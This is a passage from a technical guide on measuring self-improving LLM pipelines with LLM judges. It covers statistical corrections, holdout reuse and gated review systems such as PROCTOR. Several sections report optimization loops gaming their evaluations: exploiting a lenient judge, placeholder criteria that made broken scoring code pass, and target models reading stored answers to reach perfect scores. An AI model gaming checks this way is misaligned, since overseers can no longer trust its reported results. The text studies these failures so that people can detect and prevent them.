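The company's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it passed 66% of the starting pipeline's replies. The corrected pass rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 0.36 / 0.6, which is 60%. With these error rates, the uncorrected pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above.

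In practice, the company has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from replies that both staff and the judge have graded. Errors in those estimates carry over to the result, and the division magnifies them. Dividing by 0.6 turns a 3-point error in the numerator into a 5-point error in the result. If the judge were nearly as likely to pass a bad reply as a good one, the denominator would be close to zero and the result almost meaningless.

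### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a second method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's pass rate differs from people's on the jointly graded items, and adjusts the judge's score on the remaining items by that amount:

> estimate = judge's pass rate on the other items + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the jointly graded items)

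Suppose staff grade 100 of the old replies and pass 60, while the judge passes 66 of the same 100. The adjustment is then −6 points. If the judge passes 66% of the other 900 replies, the estimated pass rate is 60%. This estimate is correct on average, however bad the judge is, if the 100 replies are a random sample of the ones the company wants to measure.

A refinement called PPI++ rearranges the formula and adds a weight λ:

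> estimate = people's pass rate + λ · (judge's pass rate on the other items − judge's pass rate on the jointly graded items)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ estimates the weight that makes the result least variable. The correction helps because the 100 sampled emails may be easier or harder than the rest. If the judge passes a larger share of the sampled replies than of the others, the sample was probably easy, and the formula lowers the pass rate from the human labels to compensate.

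### How the methods compare

Which method gets closer to the truth with a given number of labels? Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each. Applied to the company's starting pipeline, with labels from a random sample of its replies, their formulas give:

| Method | Standard error with 100 labels and 900 other judged replies | Labels needed for a standard error of 2.5 points, with unlimited judged replies |
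|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts alone | 4.9 points | 384 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 6.7 points | 613 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.5 points | 282 |
| PPI++ | 4.0 points | 236 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than using the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the labels come from the same outputs, its variance in large samples is always higher than that of prediction-powered inference (PPI), unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ has the lowest variance any of these approaches can reach with pass/fail verdicts.

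Lee and colleagues also calculate when the Rogan-Gladen correction is better than grading by people alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favorable case, where half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 Mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

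For a judge like the company's, they say about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. But their example uses a judge score of 30%, which corresponds to a true pass rate of zero, so the interval can't extend below the estimate. With a judge score of 66% and the same 200 labels, split evenly between good and bad replies, the interval would be about 17 points wide.

In Chen and colleagues' simulations, all the corrections were nearly unbiased with 100 or 200 labels, but Rogan-Gladen was noticeably biased with 20. They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with about 40 to 50 votes per pair of models. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the original prediction-powered method, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The human votes alone would have given intervals of 24 to 26 points by the ordinary formula. The methods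 removed the judges' bias, but the judges, which often disagreed with the voters, did not make the estimates more precise in that test.

### How much a judge adds to a small sample

Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that a judge is worth:

> effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² · (1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of items people graded, N is the total number of items, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the company's old replies, ρ² is 0.385. With 100 labels out of 1,000 items, the formula gives 153, so the judge's verdicts are worth about 53 extra human labels. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, a level at which each human label counts as about one and a half. Below 0.2, he recommends improving the judge or using people's verdicts alone.

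He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each version, with 15 as the minimum. That is enough for the corrections to work as intended, but not to measure a small gain. With 30 labels and the company's judge, PPI++ has a standard error of about 7 points for a single version's pass rate.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a similar benefit on a product-search benchmark. With 30 human-graded searches, the share of relevant products among the first four results had a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 other searches reduced it to 3.50, about the same as grading 48 searches by hand. Using only 3,000 verdicts gave nearly the same result. The benefit levels off at about 100 judged items per human label because the remaining error comes from the human sample.

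In a live search system, Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 judge verdicts to rank three versions. An experiment with real customers later confirmed the ranking. The judge's uncorrected scores were too high for all three versions and couldn't separate them.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for getting more from very few labels. It calculates a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates from the items graded by both humans and the judge, then finds the pass rate and error rates within those ranges that best explain all the verdicts. This makes the estimate slightly biased but less variable. Compared with PPI++ and similar methods, it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to about 10% more labels. Estimating the error rates separately for outputs where the judge was more or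 less confident brought the reduction to about 30% in the best cases. The ranges have to come from the outputs under test, because a wrong range causes a bias that more labels won't remove.

All these methods require a random sample of items. For comparing versions, Arawjo adds that people should grade the same items in every version and that nobody should have tuned the judge on those items. A tuned judge matches people unusually well on the items used for tuning, as Wahi's code judge did, so a correction based on those items would underestimate the judge's errors on other items.

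### Why a good agreement score isn't enough

A judge can agree well with people and still need the correction. Arawjo simulated judges that favored one of two equally good versions, and ran ordinary significance tests on their scores. With ratings on a five-point scale, the tests found a nonexistent difference most often when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent bias is easier to detect when the judge has little random error. With pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement lowered the risk, but a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings about 37% of the time in one case.

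In one of Arawjo's examples, a developer adds rules for plainer writing to a prompt that produces feedback on practice job interviews. The data are simulated, so the true gain is known to be 1.5 points out of 25. Plainer feedback is shorter, and the judge gives higher ratings to longer text. Although its agreement with people is high, at 0.83, it rates the new version 0.08 points lower on 60 items. A loop that relied on these raw ratings would discard the improvement. After people grade 15 items in each version, prediction-powered inference estimates a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

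### Labels from one version can't correct another

Human labels are expensive, so a company might grade some of the starting pipeline's replies once and use those grades to correct the judge's score for every later version. The Rogan-Gladen correction seems to allow this. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the pass rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

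Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they don't. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction, was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5.

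| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's uncorrected scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the same labels for both models gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction, further from the truth than the uncorrected scores. With separate labels, the Rogan-Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval didn't contain the true value.

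Comparing the judge's accuracy on the two models first would have revealed the problem in biology, but this check isn't always enough. On math questions, the models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in the judge's accuracy could have been due to chance. The correction with shared labels still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler treats these checks only as warning signs and recommends weaker claims when the results look bad.

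This problem is worse in a self-improving pipeline because the loop keeps the versions whose bad outputs the judge is more likely to pass, whereas Fiedler's models differed by accident in how easy they were to judge.

### Solving the 66% to 84% example

The later score of 84% fits both histories described earlier. The true pass rate may have risen from 60% to 90% with an unchanged judge, or it may still be 60% while the judge's specificity has fallen from 70% to 25%.

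With only the labels from the old replies, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 90%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old difference of 6 points between the judge and the staff, giving 78%. Neither calculation uses any information about the new replies except the judge score, so each gives the same answer in both cases:

| | Better replies | Exploited judge |
|---|---|---|
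| True pass rate | 90% | 60% |
| Judge score | 84% | 84% |
| Rogan-Gladen with old labels | 90% | 90% |
| Prediction-powered inference with old labels | 78% | 78% |
| Either method with labels on the new replies | 90% | 60% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on old and new replies, which stops being true when the loop exploits the judge. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference between the judge's and people's verdicts is the same on old and new replies. That is generally false even when the loop improves replies without exploiting the judge. This judge's score is 6 points too high at a true pass rate of 60% but 6 points too low at 90%, because there are then fewer bad replies to pass by mistake and more good ones to fail.

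Changing the weight in PPI++ doesn't solve the problem. Fiedler shows that, with labels from another version, the estimate is unbiased only if the weight is 1 divided by the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. With that weight, the estimate here is 60% plus 30 points (18 divided by 0.6), or 90% again. The company therefore needs new grades for the final version's replies.

In the exploited case, if staff grade a random 100 of the new replies, they will pass about 60, and the judge will pass about 84 of the same 100. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 24-point difference from the judge score of 84% and gives 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the new specificity also gives 60% on average (0.09 / 0.15), but dividing by 0.15 raises its standard error to about 25 points. The standard error is 5.6 points for the original prediction-powered method, 4.9 for the staff's verdicts alone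 and 4.8 for PPI++.

PPI++ hardly improves on the staff's verdicts alone, because the judge's verdicts on the new replies are worth only about four extra labels, down from 53 before the loop. A company that plans its human check around the judge's original accuracy will therefore collect too few labels when it needs them most.

The same 100 labels would also show the cause. The judge fails about 10 of the 40 or so bad replies, whereas an unchanged judge would have failed about 28, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

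To measure the gain, staff should grade both versions' replies to those 100 emails, which means reading 200 replies over 10 hours. Suppose the verdicts differ on 30% of the emails and there is no true gain. The measured gain would then usually be near zero, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The reported gain of 18 points is more than three standard errors from zero, so staff could confidently reject that figure, but they could not tell a gain of 5 points from none.

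### How often the human-checked set can be used

These calculations assume that nothing about the human-checked items has influenced the pipeline. The first measurement meets this condition. If the team sees a disappointing result, runs the loop again and measures on the same items, the second measurement does not, because the team has learned something about those items even if the optimizer has never seen them.

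Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed ways to keep reusing such a set, which they call a holdout. The analyst uses the holdout only through an algorithm, Thresholdout. For each measurement the analyst submits, such as a candidate's accuracy, Thresholdout compares the values on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that the result holds up. If they differ, the analyst receives a score with random noise added. The number of measurements the holdout can support grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number for which the two values differ grows no faster than the square of its size.

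Short answers protect the set because they allow few different histories. Suppose all the earlier answers together contain k bits of information, such as k yes-or-no answers. There are then at most 2ᵏ sequences of answers the team could have received, and so at most 2ᵏ final pipelines that could have resulted. By a standard inequality, the chance that a pipeline fixed in advance scores more than t above its true pass rate on n items is at most exp(−2nt²). Even if the team ends up with the luckiest of the possible pipelines:

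> chance of overstating the pass rate by more than t ≤ 2ᵏ · exp(−2nt²)

With 300 human-checked items, this gives the following limits, each of which holds at least 95% of the time:

| Earlier answers from the same 300 items | Possible histories | Maximum overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 points |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, at most one of them "no" | 11 | 9 points |
| Ten yes-or-no answers of any kind | 1,024 | 13 points |
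| Ten exact pass rates | about 6 × 10²⁴ | 32 points |

These are worst-case limits, and a team that isn't trying to exploit the set would normally stay far below them. Still, the difference between the last two rows is a good reason to report only whether a version passed. The second row shows why a check that almost always gives the same answer reveals little.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit programs and see their scores on a public ranking. Its algorithm publishes a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, so a team can't use tiny changes in its score to work out the hidden answers. The algorithm withstood deliberate attacks and still ranked teams accurately on real submissions from the competition website Kaggle.

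The protection requires many items. A follow-up, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), finds that the number needed grows with the inverse cube of the allowed error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for an ordinary single measurement. The number needed also grows in proportion to how many accounts a participant holds. A company that lets three separate loops use one human-checked set has a similar problem, because each loop receives its own series of answers.

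For a project with a few hundred labels, the simplest choice is to use the held-out set rarely. The team can decide in advance to use it for only one or two release decisions and to reveal only whether the new version reached the required gain. If the labels are fixed answers, the team can also split them into batches and use a new batch for each decision, though this makes each estimate less precise. With q at 20% and a true gain of 5 points, the standard error is 3.1 points for a batch of 200 items and 1.8 points for all 600.

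For written replies, staff have to grade every new version's output even if the company reuses the same emails. Fresh emails only require them to grade the old version's replies as well, which at most doubles the grading work. The company can therefore draw fresh emails for each important decision.

The more versions a team tests, the more likely it is that a useless one passes, even if every test uses new items. If each useless version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. The measured gain of a version that passes also tends to be too high, because lucky versions are more likely to pass. The team should record how many versions it has tested, and should measure the released version again on items that played no part in the decision to release it.

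## Checks around the loop: leaks, broken scoring code and the order of gates

A loop with a good judge and correct labels can still keep the wrong version. The score also depends on the program that runs the pipeline and reads the judge's output, and on whether the target model can see the expected answers in advance.

### Broken scoring code

Wahi describes a failure in an early version of the loop that tuned his code judge. The optimizer replaced all the judge's scoring criteria with a short placeholder. Without criteria, the judge wrote ordinary prose instead of filling in the expected fields. The program that read its answers found no scores, so it silently entered 3 out of 5 for each one. The average distance from the human scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept the prompt as its best version. A person discovered the mistake only in a later audit.

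A constant score can do well by this measure because it's never far from the middle. If engineers gave four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, a score of 3 for all of them would be off by 0.5 on average. A judge that gave 4, 4, 3 and 5 would be off by 1.0, even though it gave the best directory the highest score. With a figure of 0.92, the original judge was slightly worse than a constant 3, which the team could have learned before starting the loop.

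Conversely, broken scoring code can block a good change. In another of Wahi's examples, a new prompt asked the target model for a list of findings instead of a single record. The findings were correct, but the scoring program could read only the old format and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding code handled the crash, either the whole run stopped or the change scored 0% and the loop discarded it.

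A program shouldn't assign a score to an output it can't read. It should count unreadable outputs separately and stop the comparison if their number jumps. An unreadable verdict from the judge gives no evidence about the reply, so the program should run the judge again. An unreadable output from the target model may be a real failure, because other software may need the old format.

Some scoring code marks correct answers wrong without crashing. Wahi's program checked whether the target model had found the faulty passage in a contract by comparing the model's quotation with the reviewer's. It divided the number of distinct words they shared by the number of distinct words across both, and required at least 0.5. If the reviewer marked a passage of 60 distinct words and the model quoted only the 25 that matter, the answer would score 25/60, or 0.42, and fail. An optimizer could raise this score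 by having the model quote more text, without making the fault easier to find.

Published code can contain such faults too. Kwatra and colleagues write that their loop ends by restoring the prompt with the highest total score, but their code restores the prompt that passed most recently and only prints the one with the highest total. In the printed run both are version 5, so the output looks right. In another printed run, the program times out waiting for the scores, and the log then records a pass. The log doesn't show which scores had arrived, but the pass rule leaves out any scorer that hasn't returned a score.

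In the tutorial's GEPA run, the starting prompt averaged 0.218 on three sections, although it had averaged 0.805 on one section in the first loop with the same four scorers. Every validation score in the GEPA log lies between 0.218 and 0.239. The average would be roughly that low if the text-similarity scorer gave about 0.9 and the other three gave zero. The cause can't be determined from the log, but a team that sees a drop this large should suspect the scoring program before the prompt.

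GEPA's final prompt in that run specifies summaries of about 60 words, which would fail the loop's length check, whose target is about 100. The optimizer had little chance of getting the length right because its feedback included neither the target nor whether the summary was too long or too short.

A team can find many of these faults before the loop starts by scoring a few outputs whose correct score is known, such as a good reply, a bad one, an empty one and one in the wrong format. After that, nobody should change the scoring program during a run. In *hills*, a tool from autolab-ai, a coding agent drafts the evaluation, and a person reviews it and freezes it with a command. Any later change starts a new history of scores, because the changed evaluation is a different measurement. Freezing prevents new faults, but an optimizer can still exploit one that was there from the start.

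### Answers within the target model's reach

In Wahi's early runs, the target models could read files, including the expected answers and the results of previous runs. They passed all 47 cases in the suite for analyzing commercial contracts, but only 68.1% in a clean run without file access or stored results. Wahi found the same pattern in six suites, where scores fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9% in clean runs.

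The leak may not account for the whole difference, because the models in the clean runs lost their tools as well as the answers. Some prompts began with an order to read a reference file. In four cases, the target model had no file access but kept trying to read the file until time ran out. Adding an instruction not to use missing tools fixed only two of these cases, because it came after the original order. The other two worked once the instruction was moved to the top and explicitly given priority. But losing a tool can't explain perfect scores on all six suites.

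Martin warns that answers can also leak by accident, through a file or version history left over from an earlier trial. Removing access is stronger protection than an instruction not to look. Ursekar and colleagues kept their test cases on a different machine from the optimizer, and Wahi's later design gives the models under test no tools.

### Test items copied into the pipeline

The optimizer can also leak answers into the pipeline by using test items as worked examples. The final GEPA prompt that Kwatra and colleagues print contains batch codes, scanner settings, a syringe volume and the name of a university pharmacy department, all apparently from the one drug filing they used. Their validation sections were also in the training data, so the score doesn't measure whether these details would help with any other filing.

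Copying examples from the feedback set into the prompt doesn't inflate the score on a properly separate selection set. It mainly makes the prompt longer and narrower. But if a company writes most of its contracts from one template, the two sets may not be truly separate, and an example copied from a feedback contract may also contain the answer to a selection contract.

Code can also memorize its test cases. *ai coding needs test train splits* (2026) describes an engineer using a coding agent to write a program that extracts abstracts from patents. The engineer worries that the program could handle 1,000 tested patents and fail on the next one, so a validation script returns only the accuracy and the average number of corrections the output needs. The agent never sees the script's patents or their correct abstracts. Because the agent is supposed to reject any change that lowers the accuracy,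 these patents form a selection set, and a final measurement would need different ones.

Wahi sets three conditions for a new example. It must use placeholders instead of real names and dates, reconstruct the pattern of a case without quoting it, and state the general principle before showing a wrong and a right action. The last condition matters most, because an example that illustrates no general principle can't meet it. A reviewing model also checks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case, and for identifiers that occur in only one case. A short program could run both checks more reliably.

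It is harder to tell a memorized rule from a specific but correct one. A maximum contract term of 12 months may come from the company's rulebook, or the optimizer may have inferred it because the failing contracts all ran longer. The wording could be the same either way, but only a rule from the rulebook would still be justified if someone replaced every test case. A reviewer therefore has to check where the rule came from.

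### PROCTOR: four roles with separate powers

Wahi built a system called PROCTOR in response to these failures. It divides the optimizer's work between two model calls and gives reviewing and applying to others:

| Role | Task | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Reads failed cases and diagnoses the cause | Suggest new wording |
| Optimizer | Turns the diagnosis into a small edit | Run tests or apply the edit |
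| Teacher | Reviews the text of the edit | Write or apply edits |
| Orchestrator | Runs tests, applies edits and keeps the records | Apply an edit that has failed a check or review |

Separating the roles keeps one faulty role from completing a bad change alone. A single model filling every role could, for example, invent a diagnosis to justify the edit it was already likely to make. The first three roles have no tools and start each round with no memory of earlier rounds. Only the prompt and a scorecard carry over, and people can read both.

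An edit passes through three gates:

1. **Mechanical checks.** The edit may add at most one example and change at most two instructions, or five if the Critic has called for a larger restructuring. It may not send the target model to files, websites or commands. The edited prompt must still be readable by the software and require the same output format.
2. **The Teacher's review.** The Teacher judges whether the edit is general, concise and consistent with the rest of the prompt, and whether the target model can carry it out.
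3. **A new test run.** The Orchestrator applies the edit and reruns the training cases.

> apply the edit only if: mechanical checks passed AND Teacher approved
>
> keep it only if: new training pass rate ≥ old training pass rate

The Teacher's approval can't override a failed mechanical check. After a failure at any gate, the Optimizer receives the reason and can retry up to three times. If it still fails, the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt. The loop stops when the training pass rate hasn't improved for three rounds.

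The format check would have stopped the change from a record to a list before it reached the scoring program. A rejection should also come with a reason, because the change was otherwise sound and the Optimizer could resubmit it in the right format.

### The frozen split and the unpassable items

Before the first edit, PROCTOR runs the whole suite once and sets aside about a fifth of the cases, with the same pass rate as the rest. The split stays fixed. After each round, the Orchestrator reads only the pass rate on the held-out cases.

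This protects the held-out cases well, but PROCTOR doesn't use them to choose which edits to keep. If the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate doesn't, the system records a warning. It still keeps or discards the edit based on the training cases, whose failures the Critic has just read. Because the same cases are used for feedback and selection, memorizing one can still help an edit get accepted.

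The warning is also unreliable for small suites. Wahi skips the held-out set when a suite has fewer than 20 cases. Larger suites usually hold out four to eight cases. The written specification allows at most eight, although the largest suite held out 19. If an edit fixed 10% of all cases and broke none, the pass rate on eight held-out cases would still be unchanged 43% of the time, and the system would then warn of overfitting.

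Another safeguard came from an authoring mistake. One contract case required the target model to report an ordinary period in the preamble as a serious violation. No correct analysis would do that, so every run without access to the stored answers failed the case. The runs with access passed it, which exposed the leak. Wahi now recommends planting such unpassable items on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an audit. He calls them canaries, after the decoy credentials that security teams plant because only an intruder would use them.

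Martin, by contrast, counts impossible tasks as a flaw in a test set, because a better pipeline should be able to close any gap below 100%. Both positions make sense if the team knows which items are impossible and leaves them out of the reported pass rate. The team should also keep them out of the failures that the optimizer reads. Otherwise the optimizer might add an instruction to report periods, which would set off a false leak alarm.

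A planted test item that no model can legitimately pass can reveal a leak nobody thought of, however the answers got out. It won't catch a model that uses stored answers only for some cases, or one that recognizes the item and deliberately fails it. Checking whether any model passed the planted item is more sensitive than waiting for a perfect total score.

### PROCTOR's record

In about 50 rounds across ten suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions:

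| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit sent the target model to files or commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Placeholder in place of the criteria | 1 |
| Unpassable item passed | 1 |

The total overstates what the automatic checks achieved. The placeholder case comes from the early prototype, and only a person had caught it. The passed item appears to be the accidental one, from before Wahi started planting such items. Two edits had too many examples only because PROCTOR's instructions allowed the Optimizer three, while the mechanical check allowed one. That leaves nine cases in which the gates clearly stopped something harmful or risky.

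In six of the nine, the Teacher had approved the edit. One of these edits cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, which on the nine-case suite would be a fall from eight passes to three. The Teacher reads only the text of an edit, which makes the edit's effect hard to predict. The test run caught the drop, and the rollback undid the edit. A test run on so few cases can't distinguish a real loss from bad luck, but a drop of that size is probably real.

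Only the suite of 100 cases was large enough for a held-out comparison. After one round of optimization, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi doubts that such similar gains are a coincidence, but they represent a net increase of nine passing cases in the training set and only two in the held-out set. If the edit changed the verdict on a fifth of the cases, the held-out gain would have a standard error of about 10 points. The held-out result is therefore compatible with either a real improvement of this size or no improvement.

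In the same run, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments in which model use is measured) to find improvements. Running and scoring the suite used about 45 million, 3,000 times as many. This is one run on one task, and the ratio would be smaller for pipelines with short inputs. The checks rejected nothing in that run, which Wahi describes as the usual case.

### What PROCTOR does not contain

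The Teacher is a language model judging text that another model has written to pass its review, so it can be too lenient in the same ways as any other judge. Retries may make this worse because the Optimizer retains the Teacher's objections during a round. A version that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may just suit the Teacher better. Wahi limits the number of attempts partly for this reason, but admits that a limit doesn't solve the problem.

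Mechanical checks catch only the problems someone anticipated. The check for forbidden tool use looks for known phrases, so an instruction with the same effect in different words would pass. Two of the worst failures in Wahi's report would also have met all four mechanical conditions. Deleting the tax rules raised the score measured against the faulty labels, and adding the preamble of favored terms raised the judge's score. Both edits would have done well in the test run, so only the Teacher could have flagged them.

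Wahi says three of his eleven kinds of failure have no mechanical remedy. Two of these are judges ranking a trivial fault above a serious one and judges rejecting a correct explanation because of its wording. He proposes dividing the judging among four models. One collects facts, one argues for the work, one argues against it, and the fourth decides. Certain proven defects would automatically limit the score. He hasn't tested this design, and writing similar limits into a single judge's prompt didn't raise its agreement with the reference scores.

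No person takes part in PROCTOR's decision to accept an edit. The design makes several kinds of bad edit less likely to survive, but it can't establish that the final pipeline is better by its users' standards.

### How published tools arrange the steps

Anthropic's tools for its coding agent Claude Code involve people mainly at the start. Martin describes two commands. The first, build-eval, helps a user build a test set. It shows the user every input and waits for confirmation, then proposes the cheapest suitable scorer, which is a program if the possible outputs are limited and otherwise a judge with a list of checkable claims. Claude grades a few cases and asks whether the user would have graded them differently. The second, hillclimb, changes the pipeline one step at a time and uses a held-out set to detect overfitting.

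A pause for approval helps only if the person can see enough to disagree. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, tried these commands on conversations with an apartment-leasing assistant. Claude asked the user to choose a failure to test before they had read any conversations. Later it showed total label counts and asked whether any case deserved a different score, which nobody could answer without seeing the cases. It also combined four separate failures into one pass/fail result. Husain was still impressed by the problems it found, and the tool's author planned to revise it. This was one trial just after release, so it's better evidence of how a human check can fail than of how the tool works now.

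Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) describes a cloud service in which people choose the starting version, the test data and the scoring criteria. After the run, they compare the candidates' scores with the starting version's, read the old and new prompts, and release the version they prefer. The workflow uses a single evaluation dataset and has no held-out step, so a team that wants an unbiased final score would have to keep some data back itself. For one type of agent, the optimizer can rewrite tool descriptions but can't run the tools to see whether the new descriptions work. Microsoft doesn't yet recommend the service for production.

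The automated loop in OpenAI's tutorial has no human step, although Kwatra and colleagues recommend that a person approve each new prompt in real use. They also advise alerting engineers when repeated rewrites fail. In the tutorial's loop, an output passes if three of the four scorers pass it or if the average score is at least 0.85. An output can therefore pass while failing the check for exact chemical names, even though a wrong name in a drug filing is a serious error. In PROCTOR, a single failed mechanical check stops an edit.

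| Tool | Where people check | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| build-eval and hillclimb | Inputs and sample grades before the loop | Yes, to detect overfitting |
| Agent optimizer | Data and criteria before the run; scores and prompts after it | No separate step |
| Self-evolving agents tutorial | Not in the automated loop; approval of new prompts advised for production | Not in the main loop; later checks on unseen data advised |
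| hills | The evaluation, before a person freezes it | Yes, agreed in advance |
| PROCTOR | Not in the decision to accept an edit | Yes, for suites of at least 20 cases, as a warning |

LangChain's engineers also approve prompts before release. PROCTOR's Teacher does much the same job, and it approved six edits that made the results worse.

### The order of gates

Cheap checks should usually come before expensive ones, but a check's usefulness matters too. If two checks reject proposals independently of each other, the cheaper order overall is to run check A before check B when:

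> cost of A / share A rejects < cost of B / share B rejects

At the token counts in PROCTOR's large run, a model review uses about 10,000 tokens, or 200,000 per rejection if it rejects 5% of edits. A full test run uses about 45 million tokens, or 90 million per rejection if it rejects half of the edits. The review saves tokens overall if it prevents more than one in 4,500 test runs, not counting the loss when it rejects a good edit.

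Some checks have to come first because every later score depends on them. The support company would start by having staff compare a sample of labels with the original emails, and by testing the scoring program on outputs with known scores. It would then run the starting pipeline twice to see how much the score varies when nothing has changed. It would also confirm that the target model can't reach the answers, and add one or two items that should be impossible to pass.

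Suppose the optimizer then proposes 50 changes, and the company uses these gates:

| Gate | Versions that reach it | Cost per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A program checks the edit's size, format, copied text and forbidden instructions | 50 | Almost nothing |
| 2. A model reviews the edit | 45 | One model call |
| 3. The pipeline answers 10 feedback emails | 40 | 10 replies and verdicts |
| 4. The pipeline answers 200 selection emails | 20 | 200 replies and verdicts |
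| 5. A person reads the final prompt and 20 replies | 1 | Over an hour |
| 6. Staff grade old and new replies to 100 fresh emails without knowing the version | 1 | 10 hours |

The third and fourth gates take 4,400 replies in total, whereas testing all 50 changes on the selection emails would take 10,000. The trial on ten emails will discard some good changes through bad luck, which is acceptable while the optimizer can easily propose more, but passing the trial shouldn't be the only reason to keep a change. At the fourth gate, the program also counts unreadable outputs and checks the unpassable items. If either check gives a warning, the loop stops until a person has looked at the outputs, however good the score is.

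Human grading comes last because it takes the most time and because using its grades to choose between versions would turn the human-checked set into a selection set. If the loop has accepted six changes one after another, grading all six versions and the original on the same 100 emails means reading 700 replies, which takes 35 hours instead of the 10 needed for two versions.

The fifth gate can save those 10 hours, because a reader may find an instruction to sound confident, an example copied from a customer's email, or 20 replies that have all doubled in length. For the sixth gate, the company should set the required gain in advance and use enough emails to detect it. Graders should see the email, the order record and the reply on one screen, which Husain's reviewers lacked. If the new version misses the required gain, the old one stays in use. Even if the new version passes, the company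 should keep the old one ready to restore.

### When to collect new labels after release

The grades from the sixth gate apply to one version of the pipeline and one period's emails, and both the pipeline and the emails can change after release. Kleinkop and colleagues studied when to update a judge as the conversations it rates change. In their default setup, updates followed a fixed schedule with growing gaps, so when the type of conversation changed after turn 214, the next update didn't come until turn 265.

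They also tested a trigger that starts an update when the average difference between the judge's scores and people's over the most recent turns becomes too large. With a window of 20 turns and a limit of 0.4 points on the five-point scale, the judge's error over the whole test was 0.49 when GEPA rewrote its prompt, compared with 0.59 on the fixed schedule. For the method that rewrites only the scoring criteria, the error was 0.47, compared with 0.53. A window of 50 turns and a limit of 0.6 reacted more slowly and, with the criteria-only method, did slightly worse than the fixed schedule.

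These results come from one kind of change and one judge model. The more sensitive trigger also updated the prompt more often. The trigger relied on human scores, which the test supplied for every turn. In the wider set of experiments, most judges improved again after the change but didn't regain their earlier advantage over the original prompt.

A small weekly sample can serve the same purpose. The support company could have staff grade 20 random replies a week, which takes an hour, and start a new round of labeling whenever they disagree with the judge on six or more. With the error rates from the earlier example of the rise to 84%, the staff and the judge would disagree on 12% of replies if the pipeline had really improved, and on 36% if the loop had exploited the judge. A 12% disagreement rate would cause a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. A 36% rate would raise the alarm in 78% of weeks,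 so a change that large would rarely go unnoticed for more than two weeks.

The share of sampled replies that staff pass also needs watching, because the replies can get worse while the judge still agrees with the staff. Twenty replies are too few to show a modest decline, but the company can combine several weeks of samples.

Some events should lead to new labels even if no alarm has gone off. A new target model can make different mistakes under the same prompt, and a new judge model has unmeasured error rates. If the company changes its refund policy, old labels may become wrong even though the emails haven't changed. A new product can bring questions that weren't in the original sample. Restarting the loop also requires fresh human grades.

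Kwatra and colleagues suggest a scheduled program that checks for new data every 24 hours and, if it finds any, reruns the evaluation and the optimization loop. For the support company, it would be safer if the program first sent a random sample of the new replies to staff for grading. Their grades could show whether the pipeline has got worse, the judge has become unreliable or the labels are out of date, and only the first is a reason to rewrite the prompt.
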